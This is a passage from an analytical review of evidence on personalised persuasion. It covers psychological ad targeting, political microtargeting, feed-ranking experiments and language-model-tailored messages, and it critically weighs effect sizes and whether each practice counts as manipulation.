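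Unpublished failures could also inflate the averages. Hao and colleagues found no sign of publication bias, but tests for it are weak with so few trials. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues had far more data and found little evidence of publication bias in direct comparisons between messages. But many results were only just statistically significant in experiments that tested whether different people responded best to different messages. This pattern suggests some upward bias in the experiments closest to the question of personal fit.

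The benefits also tend to fade. Krebs and colleagues found that effects shrank once a programme had ended, although programmes that reassessed people and updated the advice held up better than those that relied on a single questionnaire. Gold, Yau and colleagues (2021), in *Effectiveness of Digital Interventions for Reducing Behavioral Risks of Cardiovascular Disease*, reviewed digital health programmes more generally and concluded that effects may last up to six months after the end but disappear by twelve. The evidence for this is weak, since they gave 79 of the 93 reviews they rated the lowest grade for reliability. Fading may not matter much to a manipulator, who needs the effect to last only until the person buys or votes.

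### Recipients who wanted help

People in health trials have usually agreed to take part, and the messages mostly serve goals they share. The SmartCoach students heard about the programme in class, gave consent, and answered questions about their stress and social skills so that the messages could be tailored to them. Of the 1,175 students invited, 285 did not take part.

These trials could overstate what a manipulator would achieve because their participants consented. Volunteers have a reason to answer the questionnaire honestly and read what comes back, unlike the targets of a sales campaign. But the trials could also understate it, because health staff do not normally invent evidence or exploit a reader's fears. A health programme that knew the sleepless woman disliked pills would leave medication out of her letter, while a seller could describe its tablets as a plant extract. The trials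 measure how well the honest letter works, and the seller's version might do much better or put her off entirely.

A manipulator would also often have to infer people's motives from other data instead of a questionnaire. In the motivational-matching experiments, this seems to have weakened the effect only slightly. The average effect was r = 0.17 when researchers measured people's motives directly and 0.14 when they inferred them from something like nationality, a difference that was not statistically significant. The two groups of experiments differed in other ways, and direct measurement tended to work better in the few studies that compared both methods. Even so, a sender may be able to get much of whatever benefit matching offers without a person's cooperation.

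## Choosing the right ad for the right person: psychological and political targeting

Advertisers can rarely ask people to fill in a questionnaire, but platforms record what people like, click and buy. *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) tested whether Facebook likes reveal enough about personality to make advertising more effective. People had written all the ads in advance, so the experiments tested only the effect of matching existing ads to people.

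### Ads matched to personality

Facebook let advertisers target people by their likes, but it did not let them target introverts directly. The researchers had a database that linked the likes of millions of users to their scores on a 100-item personality questionnaire. They calculated the average extraversion of the people behind each like and used the likes with the highest and lowest averages to define their audiences. The introverted audience included users who liked "Stargate", and the extraverted audience included users who liked "Making People Laugh".

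The first campaign ran for seven days, advertised a British beauty retailer to women, and reached 3.1 million users. Each audience received some ads designed for introverts and some designed for extraverts. The campaign led to only 390 purchases, at these rates per 100,000 users reached:

| Audience | Ads for introverts | Ads for extraverts |
|---|---|---|
| Introverts | 15.9 | 8.1 |
| Extraverts | 11.4 | 14.4 |

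Users who saw an ad that matched their personality were 1.54 times as likely to buy as those who saw a mismatched one. The retailer paid about £8 in advertising per purchase with matched ads and nearly £13 with mismatched ones. But matching had no effect on clicks. The marketing researcher quoted in *Advertising Got Micropersonal* points out that the highest click rate came from introverts who saw ads designed for extraverts.

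As in the motivational-matching experiments, comparing matched ads with mismatched ones exaggerates the gain from personalisation. A retailer without personality data could show everyone the ads for introverts, which did better overall. If the introvert and extravert audiences were the same size, this would bring in 13.6 purchases per 100,000 users, compared with 15.1 with matching. The gain from matching would then be 11% rather than 54%. The whole gain comes from the extraverts, who made 117 purchases after matched ads and 90 after mismatched ones. Chance would produce a gap that large about one time in ten.

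The second campaign advertised a crossword app to 84,176 users and matched the ads to their openness, the preference for novelty over convention. Users who saw a matched ad were 1.31 times as likely to install the app as those who saw a mismatched one. But the ad for people low in openness did better in both audiences. Among users low in openness, 0.96% installed the app after seeing that ad and 0.41% after seeing the other. Among users high in openness, the rates were 0.54% and 0.48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Showing everyone the ad for low openness would have worked about 4% better than matching, so this is a real case in which people differ but one message is best for all of them.

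In the third campaign the researchers advertised a puzzle game to fans of similar games, who tended to be introverted. The company's usual text promised "intense action", while the new one suggested winding down after a hard day. The new text raised installations from 0.32% to 0.37%. No extraverted audience saw the two texts, so the new one may have been the better ad regardless of personality, although Matz and colleagues report additional evidence that general appeal does not explain the whole difference.

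They also argue that their estimates are conservative because they used a single like per person, and a platform has much more data. That is plausible, but they chose likes from the extremes of each trait, and matching may have less effect on the many people in the middle.

### How ad delivery can imitate a match

Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018) objected in *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity* that Matz and colleagues had not assigned the ads at random. They had defined the audiences, but Facebook's delivery system decided which members of each audience saw which ad. Such a system records who responds to an ad and shows it to more people like them. Because it does this separately for every ad, two ads aimed at the same audience can reach different kinds of people.

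This could create a false match. Suppose the wording of the beauty ads has no effect on sales, and each audience is half parents and half students.

1. Among introverts, parents buy at a rate of 20 per 100,000 and students at a rate of 10. Among extraverts, students buy at 20 and parents at 10.
2. Parents click more on the quiet ad and students click more on the lively one. The delivery system responds to the clicks, and soon 80% of the people who see the quiet ad are parents and 80% of those who see the lively ad are students.
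3. Among introverts, the quiet ad now appears to sell at 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 10 = 18 per 100,000, and the lively ad at 12.
4. Among extraverts the same sums give 12 for the quiet ad and 18 for the lively one.

Matched ads seem to sell 1.5 times as well as mismatched ones, almost exactly the published effect, although neither ad persuaded anybody.

Matz and colleagues replied that Facebook's optimisation was highly unlikely to explain their results. Their original analysis had adjusted for age in the first campaign and for age and gender in the second, and the effects of matching remained. The pattern of the results also supports them. If the system had merely found better customers for one of the ads, that ad would have done better in both audiences, which would not be a matching effect. For my example to explain the results, parents and students would need to have opposite buying habits in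 the two audiences, which would be quite a coincidence. But adjusting for age removes the bias only to the extent that age separates parents from students, and a platform sorts people by far more than age and gender. Delivery probably doesn't account for the whole effect, but the campaigns can't show how much of it is due to the messages.

The problem extends well beyond these campaigns. Platforms offer advertisers A/B tests, which split an audience at random and show each half a different ad. *The A-B Test Deception* explains that the random split is not enough, because the targeting algorithm still chooses who sees the ad within each half, and it optimises that mix of users separately for each ad. Comparing everyone in the two halves, including those who never saw an ad, would be fair, but it would measure the combined effect of the ad and its delivery. According to UBC Sauder, the University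 of British Columbia's business school, researchers at the university examined all the peer-reviewed studies they could find that used such tests on Facebook and Google, and found significant flaws.

Biased ad delivery raises concerns about manipulation as well as complicating the data. A system that steers a frightening ad for sleeping tablets towards the people who respond to it may reach the anxious 1% without the seller asking to target them. Matz and colleagues similarly raise the possibility that a casino could aim its ads at people whose traits are associated with pathological gambling.

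Telling people that they are being targeted may not protect them. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* tested a pop-up warning that appears when a political message fits the reader's personality closely enough to suggest targeting. Matched messages were still more persuasive than unmatched ones despite the warning. The effect of matching therefore does not seem to depend on concealment, which matters for accounts that define manipulation as hidden influence.

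### Pretesting political ads and assigning them by model

Survey experiments avoid the delivery problem because the researchers decide who sees which ad. Jacobs-Harukawa ran one during the 2020 presidential campaign with five ads attacking Joe Biden. Some respondents saw a randomly chosen ad, and Jacobs-Harukawa used their answers to train a model to predict how favourably a person with a given profile would view Biden after each ad. The model's predictions then determined which ads other respondents saw.

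In *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting*, Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) added a comparison between targeted ads and the best single ad, which is the comparison that matters most here. MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think* describes the design. In the first phase, more than 23,000 participants either watched one of many video ads for a policy or read only basic information about it. The policy was either universal basic income or the US Citizenship Act of 2021, an immigration bill. A machine-learning model used the results to predict which ad would work best on which people.

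In the second phase, the researchers divided more than 5,000 participants into a control group and three groups that saw ads. One group saw the ad that had performed best in the first phase, another saw a random ad, and the third saw the ads the model picked for them. The researchers also varied how many personal characteristics the model could use, from one to four.

Targeted ads were about 70% more effective than the best single ad. If the best single ad moved support by, say, 3 points on a 100-point scale, the targeted ads would have moved it by about 5. This is better evidence that personalisation helps than the Facebook campaigns provide, because the targeted ads were compared with a strong generic message. But the advantage appeared mainly for one of the two policies, and it was smaller in a second experiment, in which the model selected which policy to raise with each person. *Evaluating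 the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* compared GPT-4's targeted texts with its best untargeted ones and found no such advantage.

Targeting people by one characteristic, such as party affiliation, produced the whole gain. Adding others, such as ideology, age or moral values, didn't increase it. This may be partly because the characteristics overlap. You can already tell a good deal about someone's ideology and moral values from their party, so asking about those adds little.

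Another reason may be a shortage of data. Suppose each ad has 1,000 viewers in the first phase. Splitting them by one two-way characteristic leaves 500 in each group, while splitting them by four such characteristics leaves about 60. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error of a group's average rises from 1.1 to 3.2 points, which may be larger than the ad's effect. A model can combine information across groups, but identifying which ad suits conservative young women with a particular set of values would still be difficult.

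The experiment therefore doesn't rule out that a platform with much more data would gain from finer targeting. David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that a company selling goods through Facebook learns whether people bought them and can keep improving its targeting. Political campaigns rarely get such feedback about attitudes or votes, so the worry about fine-grained targeting may be more justified for shopping than for elections.

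### Finding a better ad for everyone

*The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context…* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports 59 experiments, run during the 2016 presidential campaign, that tested 49 ads on 34,000 people to look for differences in how they responded. The ads had small average effects on candidates' favourability and on voting intentions. The effects were similarly small for Democrats, Republicans and independents, so the averages did not conceal large effects in opposite directions.

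This result is compatible with the 70% advantage for targeting, although the two seem to conflict. Most Americans already had firm opinions of Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton in 2016, but few had them of the Citizenship Act. A large relative gain can also be small in absolute terms when the average effect is low. Two groups with the same average response could still respond best to different ads, but if all the effects are small, there isn't much to gain from knowing which ad works best for each group.

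Ads differ from one another more reliably. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments that 51 Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns ran with the testing company Swayable in 2018 and 2020. More than 500,000 respondents saw one of 617 ads or an unrelated public-service video, then said how they intended to vote. The researchers had every experiment that met their criteria, including the unsuccessful ones, so publication bias is not a concern.

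The average ad changed intended votes by 2.3 percentage points in the 2018 races, 1.2 points in the 2020 congressional and other lower-level races, and 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race. After removing the variation due to chance, the standard deviation of the ads' effects was about half the average effect, so an ad one standard deviation above the average was roughly 50% more effective than the average ad.

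Campaigns can't easily guess which ads will succeed. Hewitt and colleagues had assistants code ads for features such as tone, messenger, emotion and use of facts. Almost none of these features consistently predicted success from one set of elections to the next. Stafford, in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, suggests that campaign staff find it hard to discount their own reactions, and so mistake what works on them for what works on voters who are less interested in politics.

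Testing ads works better than guessing which will be most effective. If a campaign made ten ads whose effects followed a bell curve and could measure them perfectly, the best would be about 79% more effective than the average (1.54 × 0.51). Real tests are noisier and cost money. Hewitt and colleagues simulated campaigns that paid $15,000 to make each ad and $2.50 for each test participant. With a total budget of $5 million, testing added 15,197 votes to the 25,000 the campaign would have won without it, a gain of 61%. With $1 million, it added 1,581 votes, a gain of 32%, so testing favours the richer side.

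| Strategy | Compared with | Gain in effect |
|---|---|---|
| Best of ten political ads, measured perfectly | An average ad | 79% |
| Testing ads with a $5 million budget (simulated) | Running untested ads | 61% |
| Matching beauty ads to extraversion | The better ads for everyone | 11% |
| Matching crossword ads to openness | The better ad for everyone | −4% |
| Matching policy ads to one characteristic | The best pretested ad | 70% |

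The top two rows measure general persuasiveness, and the others measure the personalisation gain. The outcomes range from votes to purchases, so the percentages are only a rough guide. Finding a better ad for everyone seems safer than targeting, since it needs no personal data and ads differed in persuasiveness in every set of elections. Targeting can add a lot when an issue divides people by a trait the sender can observe. I wouldn't expect a 70% gain to be typical, because the gain differed so much between just two policies.

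### Repetition, turnout and what surveys miss

Survey experiments measure opinions right after a single viewing, usually among people who have agreed to watch. In a real campaign, people scroll past ads, see some dozens of times and also hear from the other side. Hewitt and colleagues therefore scaled their survey effects down to match an earlier estimate that television advertising costs about $200 per vote. They assumed that every ad's effect shrinks by the same proportion, which no one has tested. An ad with a weaker immediate effect might be the better choice if that effect lasts longer.

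Surveys also provide little evidence about mobilisation, which means getting supporters to vote or keeping opponents at home. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) tested how repeated ads affect turnout. An $8.9 million programme showed anti-Trump and pro-Biden ads on social media for eight months to persuadable voters in five closely contested states, while a randomly chosen control group did not get them. The experiment found no change in average turnout, but turnout rose by 0.4 pp among people who leaned towards Biden and fell by 0.3 pp among those who leaned towards Trump. Both changes helped Biden but nearly cancelled out in the average. The difference between the groups was only just statistically significant, so it may be smaller than 0.7 pp or absent.

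Some campaigns use deception to try to reduce turnout. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* concerns ads that, for example, encourage people to boycott an election. Some of the ads told people that they could vote from home by text message. According to PsyPost, the researchers linked records of the ads people saw to official voting records, so they did not have to rely on anyone's memory.

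But those ads weren't assigned at random, and the people they targeted may have been less likely to vote anyway. Statistical adjustment can't reliably correct for such differences. In *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement*, Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues (2018) reanalysed 15 large Facebook experiments as if they had not been randomised, and often got the wrong answer even with extensive data on the users. The link between suppression ads and lower turnout is therefore plausible but uncertain. The text-message ads are manipulative whatever their effect on turnout, and their sponsors needed only one false sentence and a list of people to send it to.

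## What recommender systems do to users: experiments on real feeds

Besides ads, platforms rank huge numbers of ordinary posts, and critics blame this ranking for making people angrier and more extreme. Several research teams have tested this claim by changing the ranking for randomly chosen users. Their results provide a baseline for judging language models because they show how selecting content affects users when the system writes none of it.

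### Switching the algorithm off and on

In 2020, Guess and colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first, while others kept the usual ranked feed. They recruited American adults that August and ran the experiment for about three months around the presidential election (Iyer, 2023, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*). Meta, which owns both platforms, collaborated with outside academics on the experiment.

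On Facebook, the chronological feed reduced the share of content from politically like-minded sources from 53.7% to 48.1% and cut uncivil content by almost half, but raised the share from untrustworthy sources by more than two thirds. Users with the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms. They did not differ significantly from the control group in political knowledge, turnout, polarisation over issues or affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other.

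A companion experiment, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, kept the ranked feed but reduced content from like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 Facebook users. The reduction had no measurable effect on eight political attitudes, including how people rated the candidates and whether they believed false claims.

A chronological feed is a poor standard for judging an algorithm, though. Tech Policy Press points out that it doesn't penalize people who post constantly and that users like its content less. The switch removed some harmful material but added harmful material of another kind, so a null result could mean the two effects cancelled out.

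Switching the algorithm off may also come too late to undo its effects. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested switching it both on and off in the summer of 2023. They paid 4,965 active American users of X to spend seven weeks on either its algorithmic feed or a chronological feed of the accounts they followed. Before the experiment, about three quarters had used the algorithmic feed, which is the default.

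Among people who had used the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on moved opinions about policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, they became 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Among people who had used the algorithmic feed, switching it off moved these opinions by 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero even though this group was three times as large. Neither switch changed affective polarisation or party loyalty.

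The accounts people follow probably explain part of this asymmetry. Users who switched to the algorithmic feed started following more conservative activists, whose posts would stay in their feeds if they switched back. Gauthier and colleagues checked what these users would have seen in a chronological feed, and found that the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher than for people who had never switched. Similarly, if the frightening clip about organ failure led our sleepless woman to follow its maker, a chronological feed would keep showing her that maker's clips.

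This could explain why Guess and colleagues found no effect on attitudes, since their participants had used ranked feeds for years. But people who choose a chronological feed may differ from other users in ways that make them respond differently. The researchers adjusted for age, education and similar characteristics, but could not adjust for personality.

### Changing which posts rank highly

Other researchers have kept the ranked feed and moved only certain posts. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes one such experiment, run on X during the 2024 presidential campaign. The 1,256 participants installed a browser extension that intercepted the feed before it appeared. A language model scored each political post for eight signs of hostility to the other party or to democratic norms.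 Support for political violence was one of the signs, and a post with at least four counted as hostile.

After three days without changes, the extension pushed hostile posts far down one group's feeds for a week, so that group saw 91% fewer of them than the control group. In a parallel experiment, the extension added hostile posts that matched the reader's politics, which raised exposure by 23%. Participants then rated the opposing party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Seeing fewer hostile posts raised the ratings by 2.1 points, and seeing more lowered them by 2.5.

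Oddly, a 23% increase had as large an effect as a 91% reduction. Each added post may have had a stronger effect because it matched the reader's side. The result could also be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval for the warming effect runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees and the one for the cooling effect is just as wide.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer test with 9,386 users of Facebook, X and Reddit. For up to six months around the same election, a browser extension applied one of five alternative rankings. For instance, some favoured posts that showed compassion or curiosity, and one added news from reliable sources. Taken together, the rankings narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties by about 1.5 degrees. Time spent on X rose by 0.32 minutes a day, while time on Facebook and Reddit fell by similar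 amounts. Users also reported slightly worse experiences.

Hiding hostile posts can also harm users. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) report a six-week experiment with 664 people in which an extension hid rude or disrespectful posts and comments. Symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 standard deviations, whereas hiding a similar share of posts at random had no effect. The hidden posts often came from people in the user's social circle, and loneliness increased.

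*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied political slant instead of hostility. The researchers built a copy of YouTube's interface and ran four experiments with 8,883 people in total. In three of them, participants started with a video on gun control or the minimum wage and then repeatedly chose the next one from four recommendations. Three of the four recommendations took the same side as the previous video in the slanted version, compared with two in the balanced version.

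Slanted recommendations changed what people watched but hardly changed their attitudes. The share of liberal videos people chose rose by 6 percentage points among liberals and fell by 12 points among conservatives. Almost all the effects on attitudes were indistinguishable from zero, and the largest significant effect of the slanted recommendations was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the fourth experiment, participants watched fixed sequences of videos, and sequences that grew more extreme changed opinions no more than sequences that stayed the same.

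### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Platform and length | Change | Effect on opinions or feelings | Effect on use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook and Instagram, about three months | Algorithm off | None detected | Much less time |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X, seven weeks | Algorithm on | Opinions 0.12 standard deviations more conservative | More engagement |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X, seven weeks | Algorithm off | None detected | No clear change |
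| Piccardi and colleagues | X, one week | 91% fewer hostile posts | 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party | No significant change |
| Stray and colleagues | Facebook, X and Reddit, up to six months | Five alternative rankings | Gap between parties 1.5 degrees smaller | Up on X, down on the others |
| Liu and colleagues | Copy of YouTube, 23 minutes on average | Slanted instead of balanced recommendations | Mostly none detected | Different videos chosen |

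The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. If a feed moves everyone slightly to the right, the distance between left and right stays the same, so a measure of polarisation will not show the change. The effects that Gauthier and colleagues found were on opinions about recent events, which are probably easier to shift than party loyalty.

The size of the change to the feed also matters. X's algorithmic feed had a modestly higher share of conservative posts than its chronological one (17.1% versus 14.6%). Piccardi and colleagues studied people whose feeds were at least 5% political, and removed nearly all posts of a kind they had picked for its likely effect on feelings. They also told participants to use X only in a web browser. Stray and colleagues could change feeds only on desktop computers, so participants who also scrolled on their phones saw the platforms' own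 rankings there.

Platforms and periods differ as well. Political news is a small part of what people see on Facebook, while political and social posts made up about a third of what participants in Piccardi and colleagues' study saw on X. Platforms can also change their algorithms at any time, even during a study.

Studies in which people leave a platform can't isolate the effect of its ranking algorithm, because leaving also removes friends, groups and ads. For example, in *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, Arceneaux, Foucault and colleagues (2024) had people deactivate Facebook during the 2022 French presidential election. Well-being rose and political knowledge fell.

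Experiments on individual users may understate the effects of feeds, because they change one person's feed while everyone else's stays the same. If a platform rewards angry posts for years, people learn to write more of them, and these posts also reach users with chronological feeds. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, note that their comparison of feeds misses this effect.

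None of these experiments isolates the personalisation gain. On X, posts in the algorithmic feed had an average of 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed, so the algorithm was selecting posts with wide appeal as well as posts that suited the individual. The recommendations in the YouTube experiments did not depend on viewing history. A controlled experiment in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) varied personalisation but tested it jointly with rewards for engagement. To isolate the gain, an experiment would have to compare a personalised feed with the best single feed for everyone.

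### What people react to and what they say they want

The sleepless woman might reply to a frightening clip and still say she would rather not see such clips. Milli and colleagues looked for this gap between behavior and stated preference on Twitter (now X) in February 2023. For each of 806 users, they collected the first ten tweets the engagement-based algorithm would have shown and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users rated all the tweets in random order, without knowing which feed each came from.

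The tweets selected by the algorithm expressed more anger than the newest tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. Reading them also made people feel worse about those opponents. When asked whether they wanted to see tweets like each one, users rated the algorithm's selection slightly higher overall (by 0.06) but its political tweets lower (by 0.18). Yet Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithmic feed.

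This is good evidence that engagement and stated preference can differ, at least for politics. It is weaker evidence that people would choose differently after careful thought. A quick answer about the twentieth tweet in a survey involves little thought, and people may give the answer that sounds better. The question also named the tweet's author, so users may have favoured accounts they already followed.

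Milli and colleagues then simulated a third feed from the tweets that each user most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but mainly because it removed tweets from the other political side, and hostility towards that side stayed about the same. People who choose deliberately may therefore get a more pleasant feed without hearing more from those they disagree with. The simulation had only about 20 tweets per user to choose from, and a platform with a much larger pool might find civil posts from the other side that people would welcome.

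Changing the objective can greatly change what a recommender shows, even when the candidates and the model stay the same. In *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*, Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) had three language models rerank YouTube's recommendations for 97 people's real viewing histories. When instructed only to match each person's history well, the models narrowed the range of political views. Two of the three also ranked conspiratorial or extreme videos higher for people who had watched such videos before. Adding instructions to broaden the range and demote such videos substantially reduced the problem in all three models. The study did not measure how the reranked lists affected viewers.

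### Whether a ranking can manipulate

Choosing which posts a user sees can be enough to manipulate them, as with the psychiatrist's advertisement, even if every post is honest. A ranking contains no message of its own that could be false, but it is designed to serve an objective. On Susser and colleagues' account, its influence counts as manipulation only if it is intentional, hidden and aimed at a weakness in how the person decides.

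The influence of feeds easily meets the condition of being hidden. Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *The Ranking Effect*, showed 585 people screenshots of Reddit's popular page with the same posts in different positions. Moving a post from the top to between sixth and tenth place cut the odds of people choosing to read it by about 40%, but they rarely named position as a reason for their choices. Likewise, 74% of Piccardi and colleagues' participants noticed no effect of the extension on their experience. In the Reddit experiment, though, position did not change how relevant, trustworthy or well made people judged a post to be.

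It is less clear whether engagement ranking exploits a weakness. Milli and colleagues' results fit the idea that the algorithm exploits an automatic reaction to anger. But a person may open an infuriating post because she wants to know what her opponents are saying, and still not want ten more like it.

Intention is the hardest condition to establish from outside, because a system that maximises engagement can acquire a political tilt without anyone wanting one. X's algorithm favoured conservative posts in 2023, when Elon Musk owned the company, but that doesn't prove a political aim. Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study that found a tilt towards right-wing content in the algorithm that Twitter introduced in 2016, under different owners.

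If a platform's owner secretly raised the weight of posts favouring one candidate, that would be manipulation even if all the posts were true. The participants in these experiments had agreed to take part, but a platform that secretly reranked everyone's posts to make users like their opponents more would be open to the same objection, despite its kinder aim. Engagement ranking falls between these cases and ordinary editing. It seems fair to call it manipulative if a company knows that it promotes posts people react to despite not wanting to, and doesn't tell them. The experiments establish some of the effects but not what any company knew, and none tested whether a recommender had learned to change people's preferences to suit its objective.

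### Weeks of scrolling and one conversation

The British study that Simon describes found that conversations with a language model moved attitudes by about 10 points on a 100-point scale. Removing hostile posts from X for a week moved feelings by 2.1 degrees, also on a 100-point scale. Because attitudes and feelings are different measures, these results don't show that a chatbot is about five times as powerful as a feed. Comparing the effects per minute would make the chatbot look far more powerful if the chat took only ten minutes, but that ratio depends on which minutes are counted.

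Per minute, a ten-minute chat looks about 145 times as strong as the feed if all time on X is counted, but about 14 times as strong if only the time spent reading the removed posts is counted. Piccardi and colleagues' participants had X open for an average of 43.8 minutes a day, or about 307 minutes over the week. The feed's effect was therefore 2.1 / 307 ≈ 0.007 degrees per minute, compared with 1 point per minute for the chat. But most of the feed was the same in both groups. People saw about 158 posts a day, of which about 17 were hostile, so the extension removed roughly 107 hostile posts over the week. At 17 seconds per post, those would take about 30 minutes to read, which makes the feed's effect 0.07 degrees per minute.

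The same correction applies to the YouTube experiments. A shift of 12 percentage points over four choices is about half a video, or a little over two minutes of viewing. The groups therefore differed in what they watched by far less than the full 23-minute session, a length Liu and colleagues defend by noting that the median exposure in comparable experiments was 101 seconds.

Dividing by minutes also assumes that every minute adds the same amount and that nothing fades. Suppose instead that each day of scrolling adds b points and that a share ρ of the accumulated effect survives to the next day. After T days the total is

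E(T) = b × (1 − ρ^T) / (1 − ρ)

If each day of scrolling adds 0.4 points (b) and 80% of the effect carries over to the next day (ρ = 0.8), the feed's total effect is 1.6 points after a week and levels off at 2 for as long as the person keeps scrolling. A single chat that starts at 10 points and fades at the same rate has 10 × 0.8⁷ = 2.1 points left after a week and practically nothing after a month. If ρ is 0.99, the feed's effect is 2.7 points after a week and 33 after six months, when the chat's is down to 1.6. In both cases, the chat has a much larger effect on the first day, and the feed has a larger one after six months.

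These values are invented, but the field results are more consistent with effects that fade quickly or level off than with effects that build steadily. Six months of alternative rankings had no larger effect on feelings than one week without hostile posts, although the rankings and the measures differed. Stray and colleagues suspect that the effects they measured had already levelled off. The same formula would apply to daily chats with a chatbot.

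Experiments on feeds and chatbots also use different comparison groups. A feed experiment compares one ranking with another, and both groups keep reading about politics. A chat experiment often compares people who had a persuasive conversation with people who had none on that subject, which makes a large difference easier to find. A fair test would give people equal time with a feed or a chatbot on the same issue, compare each with the same control group, and ask the same questions after the same delay.

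## Language models with and without personal data

Measuring the effect of giving a language model personal data is simpler than comparing a chatbot with a feed. Researchers can have the same model write for two randomly chosen groups and give it information about the readers in only one group. Several teams have run experiments like this, and their conclusions conflict.

### Tailored ads and how readers rated them

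*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports seven experiments with 1,788 participants in total. Most of the experiments worked like the Facebook campaigns Matz had led earlier. GPT-3 or ChatGPT wrote ads for different types of people, such as extraverts and introverts, and participants rated the ads or said how much they would pay for the product. Of the 33 effects the researchers tested, 30 were in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant. But most of these tests compared ads for one type of person with ads for another, so they measured matching rather than the personalisation gain.

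The last experiment did include generic ads. The researchers invited back 297 people whose personality scores they already had. ChatGPT wrote each person an ad for a weekend in Rome tailored to their most extreme trait, and everyone also saw one of five generic ads for the same trip. When the researchers compared only the first ad each person saw, the tailored ads scored 0.43 points higher on a 7-point scale, and people who saw them were willing to spend $117 more on the trip. When they compared each person's answers to both ads, the advantages shrank to 0.24 points and $58. They did the same with ads for Nike sneakers and found no significant advantage.

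Nobody spent money in this experiment. The generic ads were also easy to beat, because their prompt asked only for a short ad and participants saw one of the five at random instead of the best.

In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) had GPT-3, and later ChatGPT, rewrite real political ads from Facebook for people high or low in openness. About 800 British participants per experiment rated ten ads each. With ChatGPT, the rating fell by 0.03 points on a 5-point scale for each standard deviation between the ad's openness and the reader's. With GPT-3, the drop was only 0.01 and could have been due to chance. Participants never saw the original ads, the obvious generic comparison, so these experiments can't show a gain from personalisation either.

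The same team also measured matching with the original ads, which people had written. The drop was 0.07 points in one experiment and 0.08 in another, more than twice the figure for ChatGPT's versions. But the original ads differed in subject as well as style, so open-minded readers may have preferred the policies in some of them, whereas the two versions of each rewritten ad promoted the same thing. The larger drop therefore doesn't establish that selecting existing ads works better than generating new ones.

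### Measuring attitudes and donations

*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* measured opinions instead of ratings. In Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment with 8,587 people, GPT-4 wrote messages of about 200 words on four policy issues. Some participants read a message based on one to nine of their own characteristics, such as age or party. Others read a generic message, a message based on the wrong characteristics, or no message.

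The generic messages raised support for the policy position by an average of 6.20 percentage points, the correctly tailored ones by 4.83 and the wrongly tailored ones by 3.12. The gap between the first two could easily be due to chance (P = 0.226). But tailored messages clearly did worse than generic ones on two issues, raising support by 7.29 points versus 11.94 for sanctions against China, and by 5.62 versus 8.37 for NATO. Each additional characteristic added 0.13 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

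Hackenburg and Margetts suggest three explanations. The best arguments may depend on the issue rather than the reader. GPT-4 may also have been wrong about what various groups believe. And training on human feedback may push a model towards the most common view within a group, so that a message meant for a particular Democrat is written for a stereotypical one. The tailoring was also weak. People who read a correctly tailored message were only 4.3 percentage points more likely than those who read the generic one to say their message would appeal to someone somewhat similar to themselves.

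The donation experiments in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* measured behaviour. Each participant received a ten-cent bonus and could share it among six cancer charities, each represented by a short post. GPT-4.5 wrote half of the posts and people wrote the other half. A post was generic, tailored to the participant's combination of age, gender, politics and religiosity, or tailored to the opposite combination.

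In the first experiment, with 658 people, tailored posts raised no more money than generic ones. In the second, with 642 people, a tailored post received 13.7% of the bonus on average and a generic one 11.1%, a difference of about a quarter of a cent. These averages combine posts written by people and by the model. For the model's posts alone, the advantage was not quite statistically significant (P = 0.059).

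The researchers think tailoring worked better the second time because the human writers were addressing people like themselves. That can't explain any improvement in the model's posts, since the second experiment reused the ones from the first. Those posts showed no sign of an advantage with the first group of participants (P = 0.765) and a nearly significant advantage with the second. Chance may account for much of this difference.

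### Debates with GPT-4

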